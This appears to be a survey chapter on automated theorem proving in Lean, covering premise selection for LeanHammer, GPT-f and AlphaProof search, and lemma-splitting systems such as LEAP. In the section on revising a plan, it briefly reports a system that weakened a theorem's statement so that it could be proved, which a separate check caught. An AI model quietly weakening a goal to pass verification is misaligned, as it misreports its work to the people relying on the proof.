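Lean had no general-purpose hammer until 2025, when *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* introduced LeanHammer and its selector, LeanPremise. An earlier Lean selector, ReProver, supplies lemmas to a language model that writes the next tactic, so ReProver's training data pair each goal with the lemmas named in that tactic. A hammer has to finish the whole proof, so its selector needs different training data.

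For example, the first tactic in the Lean tutorial's proof that √2 is irrational, `rintro`, cites no lemma, so ReProver's method would record nothing for the opening goal. LeanPremise's method would pair that goal with all the lemmas in the proof, including the one about primes and powers. LeanPremise also collects lemmas that tactics such as `simp` use without naming them, and lemmas from proofs written directly as terms, without tactics. It leaves out 479 basic facts of logic that are relevant to almost everything but don't help the hammer.

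LeanPremise's developers also printed each statement with full names and no special notation, because a lemma's source code may use abbreviations and notation that depend on the surrounding file. The resulting dataset has 5.8 million pairs from about 206,000 proofs, with an average of 12 relevant lemmas per goal.

Step generators still use the narrower kind of data. *Reap* (2026), which describes a step-by-step prover, keeps a pair only if the lemma's name appears in the tactic itself. This left about 900,000 pairs from a newer version of Mathlib.

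LeanPremise trains with nearly the same loss as Magnushammer, but corrects which lemmas count as negatives. Popular lemmas occur in many proofs, so the positive for one goal in a batch is often relevant to another goal too. LeanPremise masks these lemmas, removing them from the other goal's negatives. Its largest model has only 82 million parameters. LeanPremise does no reranking, because irrelevant lemmas hurt a hammer much less than missing ones do.

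### How LeanHammer uses the lemmas

LeanHammer combines LeanPremise with four existing tools. Aesop searches for a proof inside Lean by applying rules that break a goal into smaller ones. Lean-auto translates goals into higher-order logic for the external prover Zipperposition. If Zipperposition succeeds, Duper, a weaker prover inside Lean, rebuilds the proof, as `metis` does in Isabelle.

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* gives an example about greatest common divisors:

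```
Associated y (gcd x y) ↔ y ∣ x
```

Two elements are associated if each divides the other, so the statement means that y and gcd(x, y) are associated exactly when y divides x. LeanPremise returns 32 lemmas. Aesop can apply any of them as a rule, while Zipperposition receives only the first 16. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Aesop splits the equivalence into its two directions.
2. Zipperposition proves the left-to-right direction with the lemmas ranked 1st and 6th, and Duper rebuilds the proof from those two.
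3. Zipperposition fails on the other direction. Aesop applies the 18th lemma, that two elements are associated if each divides the other. This leaves two goals, that y divides gcd(x, y) and that gcd(x, y) divides y.
4. Zipperposition and Duper prove the first of these, and the 4th lemma is exactly the second.

The 18th lemma was too far down the list for Zipperposition, so neither Zipperposition nor Aesop's built-in rules would have been enough alone.

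### Lemmas absent from training

MaSh's naive Bayes score relies on a lemma's past uses, and a new lemma has none. LeanPremise needs only the text of the statement, so it can compute a vector for a new lemma without retraining. Lean sends the goal and any new lemmas to a server, which already stores the vectors for Mathlib. The tool accepts up to 2,048 new lemmas and ignores the rest, according to Zhu (2025) in *LeanHammer*, a thread on the Lean forum. An early user waited about a minute on the first call while the server processed recent additions to Mathlib. Without a connection, LeanHammer falls back on MePo, which runs locally but selects lemmas less accurately.

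The developers tested LeanHammer on theorems from six Lean projects outside Mathlib. With lemmas chosen by LeanPremise, it proved 20.7% on average, compared with 14.9% with no lemmas and 26.1% with the lemmas used in the human proofs. LeanPremise therefore provided 52% of the gain that the lemmas from the human proofs did. The figure for Mathlib is 55%, so the selector works about as well on unfamiliar libraries. But the results varied by project. LeanPremise's lemmas raised the success rate from 6% to 24% in one project and made no difference in another.

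### Results on Mathlib

The main test used 500 Mathlib theorems that the developers kept out of training. "Recall" in the table is the share of the human proof's lemmas that appear among the selector's first 32. The last column counts a theorem as proved if any of four versions of the pipeline succeeds.

| Source of lemmas | Recall | Proved by full pipeline | Proved by any version |
|---|---|---|---|
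| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Human proof | – | 41.0% | 43.0% |

The full pipeline did worse with ReProver's lemmas than with none, because unsuitable lemmas waste time. LeanPremise and MePo often succeed on different theorems, and together they proved 37.6%. So the package's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows users how to interleave their lists of lemmas, as Sledgehammer's MeSh filter does.

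The developers also removed parts of the training method one at a time, using a medium-sized model and a separate set of theorems. Simpler data extraction reduced recall from 71.9% to 66.8% and the full pipeline's success rate from 34.6% to 33.1%. Training without the extra sampled negatives reduced recall to 59.5%, but the success rate only to 33.0%. Without masking, recall was 69.6% and the success rate 34.4%. The effects on recall are clear, but the differences in success rate amount to only a few theorems and could be partly chance.

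Translation is a bigger obstacle in Lean than in Isabelle, because Lean's types can depend on values, as in the type of lists of length n. In a test of Zipperposition without Aesop, Lean-auto could not translate 26.7% of the theorems, Zipperposition failed on another 50.4%, and Duper failed to rebuild the proof for 1.2%.

### Newer selectors

Lean's own tactics can now use selectors too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025) describes an option that lets the general-purpose tactic `grind` call whichever selector the user has installed.

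Researchers have also looked beyond a lemma's text to the network of definitions and lemmas around it. *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean* (Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski, 2025) uses this network to beat ReProver by over 25% on standard retrieval measures. *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar method with LeanHammer's selector, retrained on the same data. For theorems in Mathlib files held out of training, the new method found 78.7% of the needed lemmas in its first 16 suggestions, against 67.3% for LeanHammer's selector. On competition-style problems, the figures were only 13.8% and 2.0%.

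Better selection does not always lead to more proofs. Chen and colleagues gave selected lemmas to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a language model that writes whole proofs, and allowed it four attempts at each miniF2F problem. It solved 49.9% with no lemmas, 54.0% with lemmas from their own selector and 48.9% with lemmas from LeanHammer's. With another model, LeanHammer's selector gave the best result. Neither model had been trained to use suggested lemmas. Simple methods also remain competitive in some settings, as *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026) found for keyword search in a Lean computer science library.

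### When the right lemmas are not enough

Several experiments have removed the selection problem by supplying the lemmas from a known proof. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) did this for a new Lean hammer based on the prover Vampire. In 10 seconds per theorem, the hammer proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, or 49%. That is a strong result for automation, but about half of the theorems remained unproved even though the hammer had the lemmas cited in the original proofs.

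On harder problems, the right lemmas helped far less. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, tried `grind` on 1,484 problems. It solved 76 without help and 83 with the correct lemmas. The lemmas let `grind` solve 27 of the problems it had failed, about 2% of them, but the extra facts made it fail on 20 that it had solved before. They conclude that most of the failures came from a missing proof idea, such as an intermediate step or a construction.

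Even finding an existing lemma can require such an idea. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible (does not factor) over the integers for every prime p. Mathlib has a theorem that proves this almost immediately, but it concerns cyclotomic polynomials, which the statement does not mention. On 69 research-level theorems, LeanPremise's first ten suggestions covered 4.8% of the groups of interchangeable lemmas that the proofs needed. A system in which a language model first sketches a proof and then searches for each step covered 46.1%. The second system did better because it had a plan to guide its search, though the comparison is uneven because LeanPremise is designed to help with the current goal and did not receive the informal description that the other system had.

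LeanHammer mostly proves theorems whose human proofs take one or two lines, even when it receives the lemmas from those proofs. Zhu recommends it for steps of about that size. Like Sledgehammer, it can only combine existing lemmas, so a person still has to supply the intermediate steps of a longer proof.

Some newer systems for Isabelle give this work to a language model and keep Sledgehammer for the small steps. The proof language in *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) also lets the model name lemmas that Sledgehammer should prefer or avoid. Sledgehammer ignores any named lemma that does not exist.

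## AlphaProof: searching for a proof step by step

Hammers leave the intermediate steps of a proof to a person. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) presented GPT-f, a system in which a language model writes those steps instead. Most later step-by-step provers used the same approach, according to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024).

Automated provers rarely come up with new mathematical terms, and at OpenAI, Polu and Sutskever hoped that a language model could. One of their examples is the theorem 3 + 2 = 5. Their model, GPT-f, works in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution, so even this theorem takes several steps to prove. The library's proof starts from the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching this to the goal makes A 3 + 2 and C 5, but leaves B undetermined. The library's proof uses 4 + 1 for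 B, which leaves two easier goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5. A premise selector could suggest the theorem about A, B and C, but it would not supply the 4 + 1. GPT-f generates the theorem and the substitutions together, as one piece of text.

A proof step in GPT-f does the same job as a tactic in Lean. GPT-f learned to write these steps from a library of about 38,000 proofs containing about 3 million steps, each paired with the goal it was applied to.

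### Best-first search

The model's first suggestion is often wrong, so GPT-f explores several possible proofs at once. It builds a tree with the theorem at the root. In each expansion, it takes the open goal with the highest score and samples 32 tactics from the model. The Metamath checker rejects the tactics that do not apply and returns the new goals left by the rest. The search ends when it finds a complete proof or after a fixed number of expansions, usually 128.

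The score of a goal g is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the tactics that led to it:

```
score(g) = ln p(t₁ | g₀) + ln p(t₂ | g₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | gₙ₋₁)
```

Here g₀ is the original theorem, t₁, …, tₙ are the tactics on the path from g₀ to g, and p(tᵢ | gᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to tactic tᵢ for goal gᵢ₋₁. If a tactic leaves several goals, they all get the same score.

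*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) illustrates proof trees with a small Lean theorem that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Here is how a best-first search might prove it, with invented probabilities in brackets.

| Expansion | Goal | Score | Tactics and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + k ≤ m + k | 0 | Induction on k (0.5) leaves the goals of expansions 2 and 3. Rewriting n + k as k + n (0.3) leaves the goal of expansion 4. Lean rejects an attempt to cite n ≤ m directly (0.2). |
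| 2 | n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 | Citing n ≤ m closes the goal. |
| 3 | n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), assuming n + k ≤ m + k | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 | Removing the 1 from both sides (0.4) leaves the goal of expansion 5. |
| 4 | k + n ≤ m + k | ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 | Rewriting m + k as k + m (0.5) leaves k + n ≤ k + m, with a score of −1.90. |
| 5 | n + k ≤ m + k, assuming the same | ln (0.5 × 0.4) ≈ −1.61 | Citing the assumption closes the goal and completes the proof. |

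After expansion 3, the proof needed only one more tactic, but the search used expansion 4 on an alternative nearer the root because it had a higher score than the remaining goal. Each tactic lowers the score, so the search tends to try many short paths before it follows any one path far.

Polu and Sutskever reduced this problem by training the model to estimate the chance that it can prove a given goal. They ran searches on the training theorems, labelled every goal as proved or unproved, and trained the model to predict the labels. They then used this estimate instead of the score. When a tactic left several goals, they multiplied their estimates, because the proof needs every one. Two rounds of this training raised the success rate on a validation set from 42.6% to 47.2%. Training only on the newly found proofs, without the estimates, raised it to 43.2%.

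With 32 searches per theorem and up to 256 expansions in each, GPT-f proved 56.2% of about 1,000 test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. A model trained only on formal proofs proved 31.6% of the validation set, while one of the same size that was first trained on web pages, code and mathematical papers proved 42.6%. The Metamath community accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into its library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

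### Thor and ReProver

A model that writes tactics has to name the lemmas those tactics use, and early models were bad at this. Jiang and colleagues tested an Isabelle model and found that 28.2% of its steps without lemmas advanced the proof, compared with only 1.9% of its steps that needed lemmas.

Thor leaves the choice of lemmas to Sledgehammer. In its training proofs, a marker meaning "call the hammer" replaces each step that Sledgehammer could handle. In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, the marker replaces the command that cites `even_power` and `oddE`. The model learns when Sledgehammer is likely to work and does not have to remember the lemma names.

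Thor solves 57.0% of PISA problems, compared with 39.0% for the language model alone and 48.8% for the model and Sledgehammer working separately. Combining them works better because the model can simplify a goal until Sledgehammer can finish it.

ReProver, a Lean system from 2023, uses a neural network instead of a hammer. LeanHammer's developers compared its lemma selector with their own. Before each tactic, ReProver retrieves lemmas from those available at that point in the library. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists its score on the miniF2F test problems as 26.5% with one attempt per problem. ReProver was small, with 299 million parameters, and came with LeanDojo, a toolkit that lets other programs extract data from Lean libraries and run tactics.

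### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof is a Lean prover that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the company's method for learning chess and Go through self-play (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe how the method treats proving a theorem as something like a one-player game. The position is Lean's list of open goals and assumptions, and a move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new position or an error. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

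A neural network takes the position as input and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible tactic, as in GPT-f. The value estimates the points still to come, so a value of −6 means the proof probably needs about six more tactics. The network learned first by predicting code and mathematical text, then by imitating the proof steps in libraries such as Mathlib, and finally by attempting proofs itself.

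AlphaProof uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each round starts at the root and follows promising tactics down to a position that it has not yet expanded. The network suggests tactics for this position, Lean runs them, and the network estimates the position's value. The search then uses this estimate to update the average value of each tactic on the path. A tactic that looked good at first therefore loses value if the positions after it get low estimates, whereas in GPT-f's basic search a goal keeps its original score whatever the search finds below it.

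The rule for choosing which tactic to follow resembles a formula called PUCT. In its standard form, the search picks the tactic t with the largest value of

```
Q(t) + c · P(t) · √N / (1 + N(t))
```

Q(t) is the average value found after t, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(t) is the policy's probability for t. N(t) is how many times the search has followed t, N is the sum of these counts over all tactics at that position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c = 1 and that the search has followed tactic A 15 times and tactic B once. With Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, A's total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65. With Q = 0.3 and P = 0.3, B's total is 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.9. The search tries B next because its total is higher. B's lower Q comes from a single trial, which is weak evidence against it.

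### When a tactic leaves several goals

Lample and colleagues, who had adapted AlphaZero's search to theorem proving two years earlier, point out several ways that proving differs from chess. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, while a chess position allows only a limited number of moves. A bad tactic can leave a goal that is impossible to prove, whereas a chess player may still win after a weak move. A prover also has to prove every goal that a tactic leaves, but a chess program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies.

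HyperTree Proof Search estimates the probability of proving each goal and multiplies the results. If a tactic leaves two goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the tactic's value is 0.18. This assumes that the probabilities are independent. The search also works on all the goals of a chosen tactic in the same round, so any round could produce a complete proof.

AlphaProof measures the length of a proof by its longest branch. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals that need six more tactics each, and another leaves a single goal that needs nine. Counting the tactic itself, the first has a value of −7 and the second −10. AlphaProof therefore ranks the first higher, although the finished proof would contain 13 tactics instead of 10. When a tactic leaves several goals, the search starts with the one that looks hardest. This is sensible because work on the easy goals is wasted if the hard one turns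 out to be impossible to prove.

### Learning from 80 million statements

AlphaZero could generate unlimited training games by playing against itself, but a prover needs theorems to attempt, and people had formalized too few. Google DeepMind therefore trained a Gemini language model to translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Chen and Jiang report that this produced some 80 million formal statements.

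Many of these translations were probably wrong, but such errors matter less in training than in a benchmark. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. Lean checked both proofs and disproofs, so even a false statement could yield a correct training example.

AlphaProof trained mainly on problems that it had not solved or could solve only sometimes, since easy problems added little to its training. It was given more search time for problems it had repeatedly failed to solve. Each proof or disproof it found became training data, so the network improved and could solve harder problems. This takes a lot of computation. Chen and Jiang estimate that training took tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

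For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also train on variants of it. A language model writes simpler, more general or slightly altered versions, and AlphaProof repeats its training loop on these and the original, sometimes for days. A proof of an easier version may use a step that the original also needs, and after training the network is more likely to suggest that step.

Lample and colleagues had already found that practice on the target problems can help a lot. Their system proved 65.4% of a set of Metamath theorems after learning only from human proofs of other theorems. The figure rose to 82.6% when the system also trained on its own attempts at the unproved theorems. It was not given proofs of those theorems, but the higher figure does not measure how well a fixed model proves new theorems.

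### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate Google DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

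The four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's three solutions earned 21 of those points, which alone would have been enough for a bronze medal by the thresholds in the lecture slides *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026).

People translated the problems into formal language before the systems started, but AlphaProof still had to find the answers and prove them. Lean checked its proofs. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, chair of the committee that selected the 2024 problems, scored the solutions by the competition's rules. These checks are strong evidence that the proofs were correct. They are weaker evidence that AlphaProof could have handled the problems as contestants receive them, because its own translator, though good enough for training, did not translate the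 contest problems.

The systems also had far more time than the contestants, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours, so the silver-medal standard refers only to the score. Google DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. The quick one was presumably the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 19 seconds.

### Why long proofs are difficult

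The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of a proof. If every goal allows 32 tactics, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences of ten tactics. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the model must rank a useful tactic highly at nearly every step. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) points out that search cannot succeed if the model never proposes good steps. If Lean rejects every suggestion for a goal, the search has no information about what to try instead.

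Small error rates compound over many steps. Stoskopf gives the example of an AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. A tree search does better because it can go back and try another tactic, but it first has to detect the mistake. Lean rejects a tactic that does not apply, but it accepts one that leaves a false goal, and the search may spend much of its time trying to prove that goal.

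GPT-f's scoring rule makes long proofs harder still. Suppose that a proof needs 20 tactics after which one goal remains, and that the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The score of the last goal is 20 · ln 0.5 ≈ −13.9, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. Before reaching it, the search has to expand every other open goal with a higher score. BFS-Prover (2025) corrects for this by dividing the score by a power of the path's length:

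```
score(g) / n^α
```

Setting α = 0 gives the old rule, and α = 1 gives the average per tactic, which in the example is −0.69, the same as for a path with only one such tactic. *From Solvers to Research* reports that BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of the miniF2F test problems with one setting and 73.0% with three values of α combined.

Such results took extensive search. The same survey lists 68.4% for HunyuanProver (2024), which ran up to 600 searches per problem, each with a beam of 8 and 400 iterations. Multiplied together, these limits allow 1.9 million tries at a single school-level problem.

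A long proof also needs a plan. A person might see that a certain lemma would make the rest easy and try to prove it first. A step-by-step prover can do the same in Lean with the tactic `have`. But this adds a goal immediately, while the benefit may come many steps later, so the value estimate has to account for that later benefit. The network's input is the current goals and assumptions, so the reason for an earlier step is lost unless it appears there.

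### What later systems kept

Some later provers kept the tree search and added a planning step. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a model that first reasons about the problem in ordinary mathematical language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. Others, such as LEAP, split a theorem into lemmas before trying to prove anything.

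Later work has kept AlphaProof's training loop more than its search. Goedel-Prover (2025) writes a whole proof at once instead of searching a tree of tactics, but it learns in much the same way. Its developers generated 1.64 million formal statements, had the system attempt them, and trained it on the proofs that Lean accepted. By Stoskopf's count, those proofs covered over 800,000 statements.

By 2026, general-purpose models could write Lean proofs without tree search or special training in Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave such models a Lean file to edit, with error messages and open goals after each edit. When Lean rejected a finished attempt, the model summarized what it had learned and continued. They tested this on 100 formalized research problems with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50 of these problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, also solved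 50, with an estimated spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78, as well as all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

These models are two years newer than AlphaProof, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from dropping the tree search. In 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* had found no systematic comparison of step search with whole-proof generation. But the newer systems can produce much longer proofs. In tests by Moalla and colleagues, Lean accepted a proof of 7,124 lines, and some successful attempts took over 1,000 rounds of revision. The model still gets feedback from Lean while it works, as AlphaProof did after every tactic, but it can now rewrite any part of the proof and change its plan.

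## LEAP: splitting a theorem into lemmas

A step-by-step prover runs each tactic in Lean before it chooses the next. In whole-proof generation, a model writes the complete proof at once, often after long reasoning in ordinary language, and Lean then checks it. By 2025 this worked about as well as tree search. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) lists a version of Kimina-Prover that scored 70.8% on miniF2F by writing 1,024 whole proofs per problem. BFS-Prover, a model of the same size, reached the same score with a search budget of about 2.5 million tactics per problem.

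Lean rejects a whole proof if one line is wrong. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate of only 6.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini when it had one attempt to write a Lean proof of a competition problem, although it was good at solving such problems in ordinary language. Splitting a theorem into lemmas helps because a mistake in one lemma does not invalidate the proofs of the others. But with Sledgehammer, a person always had to think of the lemmas.

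### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used language models to split proofs into smaller steps. The method starts from a draft, an informal proof written by a person or a model. OpenAI's Codex turns the draft into a sketch, a formal Isabelle proof that states the main steps and leaves placeholders for the details. Sledgehammer and 11 standard Isabelle tactics then try to fill each placeholder.

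One of the paper's examples is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft starts from (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0 and multiplies by 28 to get 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. The result follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states each of these steps formally. Choosing 5/28 is the only inventive step, and the sketch already contains that number, so filling the gaps takes only routine algebra.

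Sledgehammer and the tactics alone proved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. With sketches based on human drafts, they proved 39.3%, and with drafts by Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, 38.9%. The rate fell to 34.0% when Codex wrote sketches without a draft, and to 30.3% when it had to write complete proofs.

The drafts did not have to be correct. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found errors in 21. In 13 of these cases, the automated prover had found a proof largely without the draft's help, and in the other eight the sketch had skipped or corrected the faulty steps. The method's main weakness was that if the prover left even one gap unfilled, the whole sketch failed and the next attempt started from scratch.

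### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Ren and colleagues used sketches to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, planned a proof in ordinary language and wrote a Lean sketch as a series of `have` statements, each ending in `sorry`. Each statement became a separate small theorem, with the earlier statements as assumptions, and a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters tried to prove it.

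Ren and colleagues chose problems that the small model could not solve in one piece but whose parts it had all proved. They joined the proofs of the parts into a complete proof and put DeepSeek-V3's plan before it. They began training DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters, on a few hundred such examples. The model then trained on further problems, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. Its proofs often did not follow its plans, so early in this stage Ren and colleagues also penalized it for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that the penalty made the model more accurate, especially on complex theorems.

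The finished model writes a whole proof at once, including its own lemmas. It solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of 658 Putnam problems. Baba and colleagues give the Putnam count as 47 and note that Ren and colleagues had by then fixed a bug that let some invalid proofs through.

### The square root of 2 as a sketch

Here is a sketch of the proof that √2 is irrational, with three lemmas:

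```
lemma even_of_sq (a b : ℕ) (h : 2*a^2 = b^2) : 2 ∣ b := by
  sorry

lemma halve (a c : ℕ) (h : 2*a^2 = (2*c)^2) : 2*c^2 = a^2 := by
  sorry

lemma not_coprime (m n : ℕ) (hm : 2 ∣ m) (hn : 2 ∣ n) :
    ¬ Nat.Coprime m n := by
  sorry

theorem sqrt_two_irrational :
    ¬ ∃ m n : ℕ, 2*m^2 = n^2 ∧ Nat.Coprime m n := by
  intro hex
  obtain ⟨m, n, h, hcop⟩ := hex
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := even_of_sq m n h
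  have hm : 2 ∣ m := even_of_sq k m (halve m k h)
  exact not_coprime m (2*k) hm (dvd_mul_right 2 k) hcop
```

The first lemma states that if 2a² = b², then b is even. The second divides an equation by 2, and the third states that two even numbers are not coprime. The proof of the theorem itself contains no `sorry`, so Lean can already confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas. A prover can work on the lemmas in any order or all at once.

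The theorem uses `even_of_sq` twice, first for n and then for m. The theorem counts as proved only when every lemma has a proof, so people need to check its statement but not the lemmas' statements.

### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose that a proof has five parts and that a model gets each one right 25% of the time. To write the whole proof in one attempt, it has to get all five right together, and the chance of this is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is

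```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%
```

Now make each part a separate lemma and allow 20 attempts at each, which is still 100 in total:

```
one lemma:   1 − (1 − 0.25)^20 ≈ 99.7%
all five:    0.997^5 ≈ 98%
```

On average, the model needs about 1,000 attempts to prove the theorem directly, but only four to prove each of the five lemmas, or 20 in total. Proving it directly takes more attempts because if one part is wrong, the model has to redo the other four even if they were correct.

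Baba and colleagues prove that, in general, if a theorem has m parts and each succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts grows like p^(−m) for a direct proof and like p^(−s) with lemmas, where s is the number of parts in the largest lemma. They also show that splitting takes fewer attempts when p is small enough, so it makes sense to try a direct proof first and split only if that fails.

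The calculation assumes that the lemmas are about equally hard. If the model instead proves four of them in 70% of attempts and the fifth in only 0.4%, the chance of getting all five right in one attempt is still about 0.1%. But with 20 attempts at each lemma, the chance of proving all five is only about 8%, slightly worse than without splitting. The calculation also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, though in practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In tests by Baba and colleagues, the success rate without feedback stopped rising after about 80 attempts. The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the lemmas.

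The most important assumption is that every lemma is true. If one is false, the prover can't prove it in any number of attempts, and the whole plan fails. If each of the five lemmas independently has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true is only 59%, and the overall chance of success falls from 98% to 58%.

False lemmas are easy to write. In the sketch above, a model might replace `even_of_sq` with the more general claim that if d divides b², then d divides b. The theorem would still follow, so Lean would accept the sketch. But the claim, though true when d is prime, is false in general, since 4 divides 2² and does not divide 2.

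Baba and colleagues' own system, Prover Agent, gained less from lemmas than one might expect from the arithmetic. Using two small provers, it solved 86.9% of the miniF2F test set before the lemma stage and 88.1% after it, a gain of about three problems out of 244. On PutnamBench, with one of the provers, the number of solved problems rose from 20 to 25 out of 659. Some of its lemmas are special cases that only help it find a method. For example, before proving that n² + an is even for every odd a, it might try a = 1 and a = 3.

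### How LEAP proves a theorem

Google researchers introduced LEAP in June 2026. It plans, splits and revises proofs using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model with no special training as a Lean prover. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows part of the system's work on a problem about polynomials. Let c₀, c₁, c₂, … be integers with c₀ ≠ 0. The problem is to show that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + c_k·xᵏ has fewer than k different real roots.

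LEAP starts from a formal statement by a person. It first tries a direct proof by writing an informal argument, translating it into Lean and using the compiler's error messages to correct it. If this fails, it writes an informal plan with lemmas and turns the plan into a Lean sketch. For the polynomial problem, the sketch defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses a k that is larger than K and at least 2. It then assumes that the polynomial does not have fewer than k roots, and uses four lemmas to derive a contradiction:

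1. The polynomial has degree k and exactly k different real roots.
2. For any such polynomial with k ≥ 2, k is at most K.
3. The chosen k is at least 2.
4. The chosen k is larger than K.

The main proof takes six lines. Lean checks that it proves the theorem from the lemmas, and LEAP uses a separate call to the language model to assess whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the theorem. LEAP then treats each lemma as a new theorem, first trying to prove it directly and then splitting it further if necessary.

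The last two lemmas follow from the choice of k, but the second lemma contains most of the mathematics, and LEAP wrote a new plan for it. For each root, the plan multiplies c_k by all the other roots. This gives k numbers whose squares add up to K. Their product is a nonzero integer, so the product of their squares is at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of the squares, K, is therefore at least k.

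Two of this plan's seven smaller lemmas are false as Kung and colleagues print them. One is an identity about any list of numbers, and its formula includes the length of the list minus 2. It holds for lists of two or more numbers. But natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, so 1 − 2 equals 0, and for the list that contains only the number 1 the identity becomes 0 = 1. The other lemma fails for the empty list for a similar reason. Neither case matters here, because the polynomial has at least two roots, but LEAP could not prove the false lemmas as stated. It solved the problem, so it must have added the missing conditions or found another route.

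LEAP records its work as a graph of goals and plans. A goal can have several plans and needs only one to succeed, but a plan succeeds only if LEAP proves all of its lemmas. When a plan looks unpromising, LEAP goes back and tries another. It keeps the lemmas it has proved, and any later plan can use them. It also rejects any plan that would make a lemma depend on itself. Once every lemma in a plan has a proof, the plan's sketch becomes a complete proof of its goal. LEAP completes proofs this way up the graph until it reaches the original theorem.

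### Revising a plan

*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) documents such revisions in more detail, following its system through a theorem of Burnside about groups of permutations. The first plan had six statements, including the theorem. Lean accepted a proof of one of them, but a separate check by the language model found that the system had weakened the statement to make it provable. Later, another check found that a lemma was false because it lacked an assumption. The system corrected both and split the lemmas it could not prove, and the final plan had 32 statements. Revision went badly in a trial run on a different theorem, where the plan grew to 58 statements and the run took 17 hours instead of the usual four or so.

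Some systems check whether a lemma is false before trying to prove it. The pipeline in *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) searches for counterexamples, and it solved 30 of 34 challenge problems in theoretical computer science. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a system that tries to prove the negation of each lemma. On the paper's benchmark, these attempts found no false lemmas that the system's other checks had missed.

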